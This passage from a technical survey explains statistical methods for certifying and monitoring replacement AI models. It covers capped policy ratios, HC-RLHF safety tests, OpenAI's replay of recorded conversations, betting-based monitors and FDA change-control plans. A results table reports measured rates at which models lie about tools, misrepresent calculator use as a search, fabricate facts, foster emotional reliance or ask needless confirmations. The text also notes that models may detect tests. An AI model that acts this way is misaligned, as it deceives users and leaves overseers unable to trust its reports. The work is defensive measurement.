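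Jin and colleagues propose three alternatives that do converge under stated conditions. One adds a penalty based on the square of each group's loss. Another applies the penalty to individuals, so it needs no data on group membership. The third gives each group a weight proportional to its share of the population times (1 + ρ × its loss in the previous round), where ρ sets the strength of the correction. For example, if groups with 70 and 30 percent of the population had losses of 0.1 and 0.4, and ρ = 1, the smaller group's weight would rise from 30 to 35 percent.

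A stronger correction requires a less sensitive population. For the third method, the condition for convergence is

ε·( 1 + (1 + ρ·M)·S/K ) < 1,

where M is the largest possible loss. With S = K and M = 1, this means that ε must be below 1/3 for ρ = 1 and below 1/7 for ρ = 5. The theorems do not cover most neural networks, because their training losses do not have the required shape.

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on real credit records with simulated responses, dividing people into two groups by age. The individual penalty reduced the gap between the groups' losses from about 0.047 to roughly 0.03 but raised the overall loss. The other two methods barely changed the gap. The researchers wrote the rule for how people responded to the model, so the experiment shows that the methods can work under such a rule, but not how real borrowers would respond.

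## Language models checked against an earlier model's data

A hospital has to use a new risk model to see how clinicians will respond to it, but the developer of a language model can test the replacement on prompts that users sent to the deployed baseline and check the answers before any user sees them. The developer can also calculate how likely each model is to give a particular answer, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. These two methods make it easier to correct for the change of model, but they don't show what users will ask in the future.

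### Capping the departure from a safe model

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use these probabilities to decide how far a developer can move from a safe model β towards an optimised but untested model π. The user sets the highest acceptable average harm, τ, and recorded answers from β determine the permitted distance. Many earlier methods also keep a new model close to an old one, but the user has to choose a penalty or distance limit and learn by trial and error how much harm it permits.

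The method limits the ratio π/β with a cap c. For a prompt x, the capped model gives each answer a a probability proportional to

min( π(a | x), c·β(a | x) ).

This reduces the probability of any answer that π favours much more than β did. Rescaling then brings the total back to 1.

Suppose that, for some prompt, β gives a plain answer 90 percent of the time, a better answer 9 percent and an unsafe answer 1 percent. The optimised model gives them 20, 40 and 40 percent of the time. With c = 2, the smaller of the optimised model's probability and twice β's is 20, 18 and 2 percent for the three answers. These add up to 40 percent, so rescaling them to total 100 percent gives 50, 45 and 5 percent.

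| Cap c | Plain answer, % | Better answer, % | Unsafe answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (same as β) | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 10 | 29 | 57 | 14 |
| No cap (same as π) | 20 | 40 | 40 |

Because of the rescaling, the unsafe answer is five times as likely as under β when c = 2, not twice as likely.

The developer can use the capped model without retraining π or β. In rejection sampling, π drafts an answer and the system accepts it with probability c·β/π, or always if this is above 1. With c = 2, the system accepts every plain answer, 45 percent of the better ones and 5 percent of the unsafe ones. It accepts 40 percent of drafts overall, so each answer takes 2.5 drafts on average. When the cap is low, drafting from β and rejecting some of its answers is more efficient.

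A cap on whole answers can be very restrictive when answers are long, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If π makes each of 200 tokens 5 percent more likely than β did, the ratio for the whole answer is about 17,000.

### Choosing the cap

The developer has records of β's answers and knows which violated the constraint. It can use these records, with importance weights, to estimate the violation rate under any cap. Choosing the highest cap that looks safe biases the estimate, because a model is more likely to look safe when chance has made its estimated violation rate too low.

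Seldonian algorithms deal with this by testing the chosen candidate on separate data. Prinster and colleagues instead restrict the search, which starts with the lowest cap and moves up, stopping before the first one whose estimate exceeds τ. If the estimates for caps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 3, 5, 8, 11 and 9 percent, and τ is 10 percent, the search selects 4. It never reaches 16, even though the estimate for that cap is also below τ.

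Each estimate also includes an imaginary future case with the worst possible harm and the largest weight such a case could have. If 5 of 99 records are violations and all weights equal 1, the adjusted rate is (5 + 1)/100, or 6 percent. If a higher cap raised the largest possible weight to 10 but left the recorded weights unchanged, the adjusted rate would be (5 + 10)/109, or 13.8 percent. A developer therefore needs more records to justify a higher cap.

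Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm is then at most

τ + max(τ, B − τ)·s,

where B is the largest possible harm from one answer and s measures how sensitive the cap is to single records. If replacing one record with another changes the chosen cap by 1 percent on average, s is 0.01. With τ = 10 percent and B = 1, the bound is 10.9 percent.

The proof requires the baseline itself to meet the limit τ. It also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute in practice. The researchers therefore treat all the earlier models as a single mixture and use the largest weight in a sample in place of the largest possible weight. The theorem doesn't cover the error from these approximations.

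### Average risk and high confidence

The bound applies to an average over prompts and over the datasets the developer might have collected. The Seldonian guarantee instead limits how often the procedure returns a model that violates the constraint.

Suppose the limit is a 10 percent violation rate. If 80 percent of possible record sets lead to a model with a 5 percent rate, and the other 20 percent lead to one with a 30 percent rate, the average is 10 percent. This satisfies a guarantee on average risk, but a Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 could return a model over the limit for at most 5 percent of record sets. Conversely, if 95 percent of record sets lead to a rate of 10 percent and 5 percent lead to a rate of 100 percent, the Seldonian guarantee holds, but the average is 14.5 percent.

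Prinster and colleagues therefore say that neither guarantee is always stronger. For a developer that will release one model to millions of people, a high-confidence guarantee seems more relevant, because the developer has no other releases to average over. It could derive such a guarantee from the average one, but only by setting a much stricter limit. To be 95 percent sure that the rate is at most 10 percent, it would have to limit the average to 0.5 percent.

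When the optimised model is unsafe, conformal policy control can still make a restrained version of it usable by applying the cap, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can only reject the model.

### Three experiments with fixed rules

In the first experiment, Prinster and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, which another model had split into separate claims. The system removes claims with low confidence scores, and the constraint limits the share of the remaining claims that are false. A stricter cut-off can raise this share. For example, if 2 of 10 claims are false and the cut-off removes 4 true ones, the false share rises from 20 to 33 percent. They tested a more general version of the search, which adjusts the cut-off rather than the model. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average false share stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many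 true claims as two alternatives.

The second experiment concerned active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the cases it learns from next. The researchers used data on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, and marked some cases as off limits. With τ = 20 percent, the cap kept violations at the target while prediction error fell, sometimes to a lower level than without a cap.

The third used a small language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols, as an artificial version of protein design. Without a cap, more than 80 percent of its designs were soon infeasible. The cap controlled this rate, and limits above 60 percent produced slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A limit of 60 percent is reasonable when a violation wastes a trial, but not when a violation means harmful medical advice.

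The rules for what counted as a violation stayed the same throughout each experiment. The results therefore support the correction when the model changes, even repeatedly, but the experiments didn't test it when the world changes.

### What a cap permits when prompts change

Prinster and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes a stationary environment. They say that if the mix of prompts shifts, the developer may have to recalibrate or accept some loss of control.

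The effect is easiest to see with a cap of 3 on the final ratio, after rescaling. Let ℓ be 1 for an answer that violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. If the safe model violates it 2 percent of the time, then

violation rate of the capped model = average over x of Σ π(a | x)·ℓ(x, a)
≤ average over x of Σ 3·β(a | x)·ℓ(x, a) = 3 × 2 = 6 percent,

where π now stands for the capped model and the sums run over possible answers. The rate reaches 6 percent only if the capped model makes every violating answer three times as likely.

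Suppose users then start asking riskier questions, and the safe model's violation rate on these prompts would be 4 percent. The same cap now allows up to 12 percent. Because the inequality holds for each prompt separately, the capped model still causes at most three times as many violations as the safe model would on these prompts, but the cap no longer guarantees the fixed limit of 6 percent.

To restore that limit, the developer would have to lower the cap on the final ratio to 1.5. It can learn that the cap is too high by checking the safe model's answers to a sample of new prompts, which may take only days.

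### A safety test that relies on a learned cost model

Someone also has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and developers often leave this to another model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, do so in a Seldonian algorithm for language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training raises the language model's average reward. The new method, HC-RLHF, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The constraint is

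g(π) = average cost of π's responses − τ.

The algorithm trains a candidate under a stricter version of this constraint, then runs the safety test on held-out prompts. Because the candidate generates new responses to these prompts, the test needs no importance weights and can evaluate answers that the baseline would never have given.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost over prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts is at most τ. Individual responses can still have a cost above τ. For example, if 99 percent of responses have a cost of −5 and 1 percent have a cost of 50, the average is −4.45, which satisfies the limit when τ = 0.

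In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that violated the constraint. This result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5 percent, so it only narrowly supports the guarantee of at most 10 percent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a guarantee, in one trial at each of five cost limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest.

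Like Prinster and colleagues, they assume the distribution of prompts stays the same. They warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. Either change could raise the average cost above the limit, much as a larger share of group B raised the university's overall error rate.

The cost model can also go out of date, even if the prompts don't change, because it learned from people's judgements of earlier responses. If doctors later find that a common drug dose is dangerous, the cost model will still give a low cost to a response that recommends it. This is a concept shift. A new safety test that used the same cost model would miss it, even with fresh prompts. The replacement model may also write kinds of responses that nobody had judged when the cost model was trained.

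The meaning of a zero cost is uncertain because the cost model's training depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the human comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. A developer could avoid both this problem and the reliance on the earlier model's data by asking people to judge a recent sample of the replacement's responses. If 1 percent of 1,000 responses were harmful, the t-test would give an upper bound of about 1.5 percent on the rate of harmful responses.

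### Replaying recorded conversations

Neither method has a published test on prompts from a later date, but OpenAI has compared forecasts made from old conversations with how the new model behaved after release. Its researchers described "production evaluations" in December 2025 and reported a larger study in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Another model then checks each response for unwanted behaviour. The share of responses with a given behaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will show it after release.

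The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. To forecast the rates of 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed earlier conversations with GPT-5.2. They registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026 and revised them in April, after improving the method but before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates.

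Replaying real conversations also reduces the risk, found in artificial tests, that a model will detect the test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 percent of real ones and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of conversations in each group of traditional evaluations.

### Predicted and observed rates

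The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Assistance with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
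| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were within a factor of about 1.5 of the observed rate. The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly.

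But the forecast rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. With about 200,000 replayed conversations, the forecast rate corresponds to about three cases, and its 95 percent upper confidence bound would be about 4 per 100,000. A safety test with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would therefore have passed GPT-5.4 if it allowed only for sampling error.

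Williams and colleagues had expected replay to be more accurate than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average (p = 0.66), partly because many rates hardly changed. Eleven behaviours changed in rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay was more accurate for eight of them. These behaviours matter most, but a developer can't identify them until after release.

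Replay did better than OpenAI's existing method, which uses prompts that had previously caused bad behaviour. Over three releases, there were 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, and the existing method predicted seven.

### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from the period when it was in use. These had the right mix of prompts, so any remaining difference from the observed rates came from the replay system, which didn't fully reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT. That mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect replay system.

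The shift in prompts therefore mattered less than one might expect, but the two models came out only a few months apart and people used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues caution that the results don't show how well replay would work after a large jump in capability. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between consecutive models. This variation suggests that conditions weren't stationary even while a single model was in use, though changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of it.

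A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), replayed about 100,000 much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Most forecasts were still informative, but errors could be large, with 95 percent of forecasts falling within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. For six behaviours associated with tool use or longer tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat's conversations are mostly short and contain few such tasks, so both their age and their type may have contributed to the errors.

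A developer could use past forecast errors to set a margin for its next safety test. Doubling the GPT-5.4 forecasts would have covered the observed rates of 15 of the 20 behaviours, and quadrupling them would have covered all but calculator hacking. But twenty behaviours from one release are a small basis for such a rule, since a fault in the replay system can affect many of them at once.

### What replayed conversations miss

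A replayed conversation contains the messages a user wrote to the old model. If the new model is better at programming, people may give it larger projects, and if it is warmer, they may confide in it more. People who want harmful content will look for prompts that work on the new model. Replay can't show these performative shifts in advance.

OpenAI's method also replaces only one response, but a harm that develops over a long conversation, such as emotional reliance, could depend on how the user reacts to the new model's earlier responses. Preliminary attempts to simulate several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, although a simulated user may not react as a real one would.

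OpenAI says the method also can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so it can miss rare harms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The main study excluded business customers, programmers' direct access to the models, conversations with attachments, and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so its forecasts may not apply in those cases.

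Replay is harder still when a model acts on files or websites. Letting an untested model use real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of its actions. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6 percent of the time. Giving the simulator access to the original code, past results and read-only network services raised this to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

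Even a realistic simulation of recorded tasks can't include tasks that nobody gave the old model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI found failures its existing pre-release evaluations had missed during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, and added monitoring of whole task sequences before restoring limited access.

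## Monitoring a replacement after release

Once a replacement model is in use, the organisation can check it against the outcomes of the model's own decisions. These outcomes reflect current conditions, and they need no importance weights because the replacement made the decisions. The organisation can use them to detect that a certified model is violating its constraint now, though not to prove that it will be safe next year. However, someone who checks the figures every week will eventually see a run of bad luck that looks like a violation.

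### A test that stays valid however often one looks

Let L be the loss in one case, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let τ be the highest average loss that the constraint allows. If L is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise, τ is a limit on the harm rate. A constraint on savings also fits this form. If savings lie between 0 and 20 percent of income and must average at least 6 percent, the bank can set L = 1 − savings/20 and τ = 0.7.

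The monitor starts at 1 and, after each outcome, multiplies the running total by

1 + λ(L − τ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1/τ, chosen in advance. The alarm goes off when the product reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that losses will exceed τ. With τ = 0.1 and λ = 1, each harm multiplies the money by 1.9 and each harmless case multiplies it by 0.9. If the harm rate is 10 percent, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average, and at a lower harm rate the money shrinks on average.

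Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. Since no bet is favourable, the average final amount is at most 1, and the amount is never negative. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5 percent, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent over the whole life of the model, even if someone checks the product after every case. This result is called Ville's inequality.

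An ordinary test is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compared a standard confidence bound with one based on betting, allowing each a 10 percent error rate. Both stayed within that rate when checked once. When they were checked repeatedly as data arrived, the standard bound's error rate soon passed 10 percent, but the betting bound's did not. Dividing the 10 percent among the checks repairs the standard method but makes it slow to detect real harm. If the first check gets half of the 10 percent and each later check gets half as much as the one before, the tenth gets only 0.01 percent.

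The choice of λ affects how quickly the product reaches 20, but not the false-alarm guarantee. The table shows the approximate number of outcomes this takes when τ is 10 percent, based on the product's average growth rate.

| True harm rate, % | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,440 | product tends to shrink | product tends to shrink |
| 15 | 390 | 250 | 450 |
| 20 | 180 | 90 | 70 |

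Large bets detect severe harm quickly but may never detect a small excess. An organisation can avoid guessing the right bet size by dividing the initial 1 among several values of λ and adding up the results, which preserves the guarantee.

### When the harm starts late

This test is slow to detect a rise in harm after a long period with a low harm rate. If the harm rate is 5 percent for the first 1,000 cases, the product with λ = 0.5 falls to about 10⁻¹³. If the rate then jumps to 15 percent, the test needs about 2,700 more outcomes to raise an alarm, compared with about 250 if the rate had been 15 percent from the start.

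The remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise the alarm when any test reaches the threshold. But with this many tests, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee is now about the average number of cases before the first one. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classic result that this average is at least 1/δ. For δ = 0.05 that guarantees an average of only 20 cases, so an organisation needs a much higher threshold than before.

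### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many shifts do no damage, and an organisation that stops a model after each of them will waste time and money. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for a rise in the loss itself. They compute an upper confidence bound on the average loss in the old records and a lower confidence bound on the average loss since release. The alarm goes off when

lower bound since release > upper bound in the records + tolerance.

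The user chooses the tolerance and can also replace the whole right-hand side with a fixed limit. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most δ. One version of the lower bound stays valid when the loss keeps drifting, because it applies to the average loss since release. But this average responds slowly to new harm. If the loss doubles from 10 to 20 percent after 1,000 cases, the average after 200 more is still only 11.7 percent.

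In the simulations, the old records contained 1,000 cases, which made the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points higher than the recorded error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, a model with a recorded error rate of 10 percent would set off the alarm only when the lower bound on its error rate since release passed 17.5 percent. The test is designed to ignore smaller increases, so an organisation whose safety constraint has little slack should use the fixed limit.

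They also tested image classifiers on distorted pictures. Of three distortions of handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the picture consistently harmed the classifier, although it looked like the mildest to a person. In another test, fog on photographs consistently set off the alarm only at its heaviest level. How severe a shift looks is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects a model.

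### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) developed WATCH, a monitor that adjusts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm when adjustment fails. For each new case, WATCH measures the model's error and computes p, the share of earlier errors that are larger, with the new case included and ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but it tends to be small when errors grow.

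WATCH then bets on p in the same way that the earlier test bets on L. A bet that p will be small multiplies the money by 1 − (p − 0.5), so if p is 0.1, the money is multiplied by 1.4. Other bets favour large values of p or leave the money unchanged, and a fixed rule moves money between the bets.

Without adjustment, this test would raise an alarm after any change in the errors, including an improvement. WATCH therefore runs a second test on the inputs alone. When that test finds a change, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from old ones and uses its output to give more weight to old cases that resemble recent ones. If only the mix of people has changed and the weights are right, p is again evenly spread and the money doesn't grow.

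The two tests also suggest a cause. If both detect a change, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for, and if only the test on errors does, it is a concept shift. This rule would misclassify a concept shift that coincides with a change in the mix of inputs, a combination that is probably common.

In an experiment on medical spending data, the researchers changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases without making the predictions less reliable. The unadjusted test raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH adapted to the change and did not raise one. With photographs, WATCH raised an alarm for severe changes in brightness but not for mild or moderate ones.

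Prinster and colleagues measured how many cases passed between a concept shift and the alarm, averaged over 200 runs. They set the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent for the tests without restarts, and the average time to a false alarm to 20,000 cases for the tests with restarts.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
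| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, WATCH was three to five times as fast. With restarts, it was only slightly faster on the first data set and no faster on the second. The comparison also favours WATCH because it responds to any change in the pattern of errors, whereas the other method responds only to evidence that a specific loss has risen. An alarm from WATCH is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model has violated its safety constraint.

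Prinster and colleagues later corrected a theorem in the paper after finding a gap during a review with an AI model, Claude Opus 5. The corrected theorem adds the condition that new data may depend on which earlier cases occurred but not on their order. They say this condition holds automatically in the setting they tested, so the experiments are unaffected.

### Waiting two years for the evidence

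These tests count outcomes, and in lending the outcomes are slow. Suppose a bank wants to detect a harm rate 5 percentage points above its limit, with δ = 0.05. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality with a fixed sample has a margin of 5 points when

m = ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 599.

At 100 applicants a month, about 600 people will pass through the model in six months, and the last of them will have an outcome two years later, for a total of 30 months. Even then, if the true excess is exactly 5 points, the observed excess will reach the margin only about half the time.

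If the limit is 10 percent and the true rate is 15 percent, the betting test with λ = 0.5 needs about 250 outcomes, so it raises an alarm after 26 or 27 months. By then the bank has judged about 2,650 people with the replacement, compared with 3,000 for the Hoeffding test. At 5 extra harms per 100 people, that is about 130 extra harms instead of 150. A better test helps a little, but most of the delay is the wait for the first outcomes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that the expected delay of its procedure is shorter when the rise in loss is greater, but that delay is also measured in number of outcomes and doesn't include the time each one takes.

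A bank should add each month's borrowers to the test only when all of them have reached the two-year mark. A default can become known after three months, but a borrower counts as a success only after two years without one. If the bank counted each outcome as soon as it was known, nearly all the outcomes early in the monitoring period would be defaults, and the alarm would go off even for a safe model.

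### Detecting harm without outcomes

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the wait for labels in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by training a second model to predict, from the inputs, where the first model would make large errors. Such predictions are often poor, but they may still separate high-error cases from the rest. They used labelled records to choose a cut-off at which few of the flagged cases were false positives, then tracked the share of new cases above it. An alarm went off when this share rose significantly.

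The table compares this method with a simpler one that averages the predicted errors. The first two rows come from shifts the researchers created in four data sets. The other rows come from classifiers trained on one US state's income data for 2014 and used in other states and years up to 2018.

| Test and method | Harmful shifts detected, % | False alarms among alarms, % |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts, share of flagged cases | 83 | 11 |
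| Artificial shifts, average predicted error | 67 | 41 |
| Income data, share of flagged cases | 48 | 2 |
| Income data, average predicted error | 1 | 19 |

On the income data, the better method's alarms were reliable and came on average about 430 cases after the shift began. But it missed half of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety.

Its false-alarm guarantee requires that flagged cases with low errors do not become more common after release. Amoukou and colleagues find only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. Concept shift is a more serious problem. The alarm depends only on inputs, so if the same kinds of people keep applying but more of them default, the share of flagged cases stays the same and an alarm is no more likely than if nothing had changed. In the lending example, a rise in interest rates would have this effect.

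*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that outcomes can sometimes be inferred from inputs under stronger assumptions. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes label shift, in which only the shares of repayers and defaulters change. Under this assumption, if the earlier classifier accepts 80 percent of repayers and 20 percent of defaulters, a fall in its acceptance rate from 68 to 62 percent would mean that the share of repayers had fallen from 80 to 70 percent. But if a recession causes people with good applications to default, the assumption is false and the acceptance rate may not change.

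Another approach corrects predicted outcomes with a smaller number of real ones. If the predictions give a harm rate of 8 percent for all recent cases, but cases with known outcomes show that the predictions are 3 points too low, the corrected estimate is 11 percent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this kind of correction to monitoring. The method suits a hospital that can have experts check a sample of this week's cases. A bank can't do the same for a two-year outcome, because its known outcomes come from people who applied at least two years ago.

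### Early outcomes as a proxy

A bank could instead monitor something that happens sooner, such as a missed payment in the first six months. With 600 borrowers, it would have an answer after 12 months rather than 30. This proxy is useful only if it still predicts the final outcome as it did in the bank's old records.

Suppose that in the records, half of the borrowers who miss an early payment default within two years, compared with 5 percent of the others. Under the baseline, 10 percent miss a payment, so the default rate is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 percent. Under the replacement, 8 percent do, so the bank expects a default rate of 8.6 percent, below its limit of 10 percent. But if living costs rise in the second year and the default rate among the others reaches 9 percent, the true rate is 0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 9 = 12.3 percent, which is higher than the baseline's 9.5 percent even though the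 proxy, missed early payments, improved.

This can happen without any change in the economy. A loan may raise a borrower's savings at six months, while some of the money is still in the account, and lower them at two years, after the borrower has paid interest. A replacement that approves more such loans would score better on the proxy while doing more harm. The risk is greater if the bank also used the proxy to search for the model, because the search favours any candidate that improves the proxy, however it does so.

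Using a proxy to stop a model early is therefore safer than using it to declare the model safe. The bank can run one test on the proxy and another on the final outcome, each with half of δ, and recheck the link between the proxy and the outcome whenever a group of borrowers reaches two years.

### Keeping some cases on the baseline

An organisation can also keep using the baseline for a random share of cases. This directly tests a same-date constraint, which requires the replacement to do at least as well as the baseline under the same conditions. The people assigned to each model arrive in the same months and face the same economy, so the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the effect of changing the model. The estimate doesn't rely on old records, importance weights or a forecast.

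The betting test needs only a small change. The monitor pairs each person judged by the baseline with one judged by the replacement in the same month, and computes D, the loss under the replacement minus the loss under the baseline. It then multiplies the running product by 1 + λD, with λ between 0 and 1. If the replacement is no worse than the baseline, the average factor is at most 1, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

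The comparison also helps find the cause of a problem. If losses rise in both groups, something outside the models has probably changed, and going back to the baseline won't help. If losses rise only under the replacement, going back probably will help.

The main statistical drawback is that the bank must estimate two averages instead of one. For harm rates around 10 percent and δ = 0.05, a t-test of the replacement's rate against a fixed limit needs about 100 people for a margin of 5 percentage points. The table shows what the comparison needs for the same margin, with 100 applicants a month and two-year outcomes.

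| Share on the baseline, % | People needed | Number on the baseline | Months until the last outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 390 | 195 | 28 |
| 20 | 610 | 122 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,080 | 108 | 35 |
| 5 | 2,050 | 103 | 45 |

A smaller share keeps fewer people on the old model but delays the result. If the bank continues the split while it waits, more people are assessed with the old model. With a 10 percent share, the bank will have used the old model to assess about 350 people by the end of month 35.

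People kept on the old model miss out if the replacement is better and avoid harm if it is worse. In the earlier example, where the replacement raised average savings from 5.0 to 5.6 percent of income, they would save an average of 0.6 percentage points less. The ethical objection is weaker than for withholding predictions altogether, since they still get the model that everyone had until recently. It becomes stronger as evidence for the replacement accumulates.

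The calculation is the same if the replacement gets the small share instead. A bank that tries the replacement on 10 percent of applicants learns as much in 35 months as one that tries it on 90 percent, but exposes about 350 people to a possible mistake instead of about 3,150. However, most applicants wait longer for any improvement.

The comparison can still miss harm that spreads from one group to the other. In the hospital example, clinicians ignored more alerts when a new model issued too many. If the same clinicians treat both groups, they may also start to ignore the baseline's alerts, and the difference between the groups will understate the harm. Assigning whole hospitals to one model avoids this but requires many hospitals. A trial on 10 percent of patients can also miss changes in clinicians' behavior that appear only when the new model covers all patients.

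### Updating a medical model under an approved plan

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to the device's AI model. If the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan, it can make them without applying again for each one. The rules for these plans cover the FDA's three main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

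The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. It replaced a December 2024 version with the same title and the same three parts. The 2024 version also recommends that manufacturers consider the patients for whom they intend the device, including their race, sex, age and severity of disease, so that an updated model still suits them.

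The methods section most resembles the safety test in this field. According to a summary of the current guidance by StarFish Medical, a device development company, it must contain acceptance criteria set in advance and cover these matters:

- how the manufacturer will collect and label new data for training and testing, keep the test data separate and check for bias;
- which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining;
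- the study designs, measures, statistical tests and thresholds that decide whether an update is acceptable;
- how the manufacturer will introduce the update.

An update that fails the plan's criteria cannot go ahead, much as a Seldonian algorithm returns No Solution Found. The earlier version then remains in use, even if it has become unsafe. Test data can also be out of date. If a manufacturer sets a threshold in 2026 and tests an update in 2029 on patients from 2025, a pass shows only that the update met the criterion for patients the manufacturer no longer serves. A plan can prevent this by requiring recent test data for each update.

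The guidance makes recommendations, but the FDA expects manufacturers to follow any plan it has authorised. According to the FDA's 2024 text, a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction.

The 2024 text recommends that, as manufacturers introduce modifications, they update the labelling with a summary of current performance, the data used and how users will learn of changes. Manufacturers must also follow the FDA's general quality rules, including those on faulty products and corrective action, whether or not they have updated the model. These provisions do not specify which statistical monitor to use. A manufacturer could name an alarm from a sequential test as the trigger for retraining, and state the loss, the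 limit and δ in advance.

The FDA has addressed monitoring over a device's life in separate documents. Its guidance on life-cycle management was listed as a draft in July 2025 (Nichols, *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices*, 2025). On 18 August 2026, the agency issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes monitoring after release among its topics (FDA, 2026). The paper sets no current requirements, and comments are due by 19 October 2026 (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

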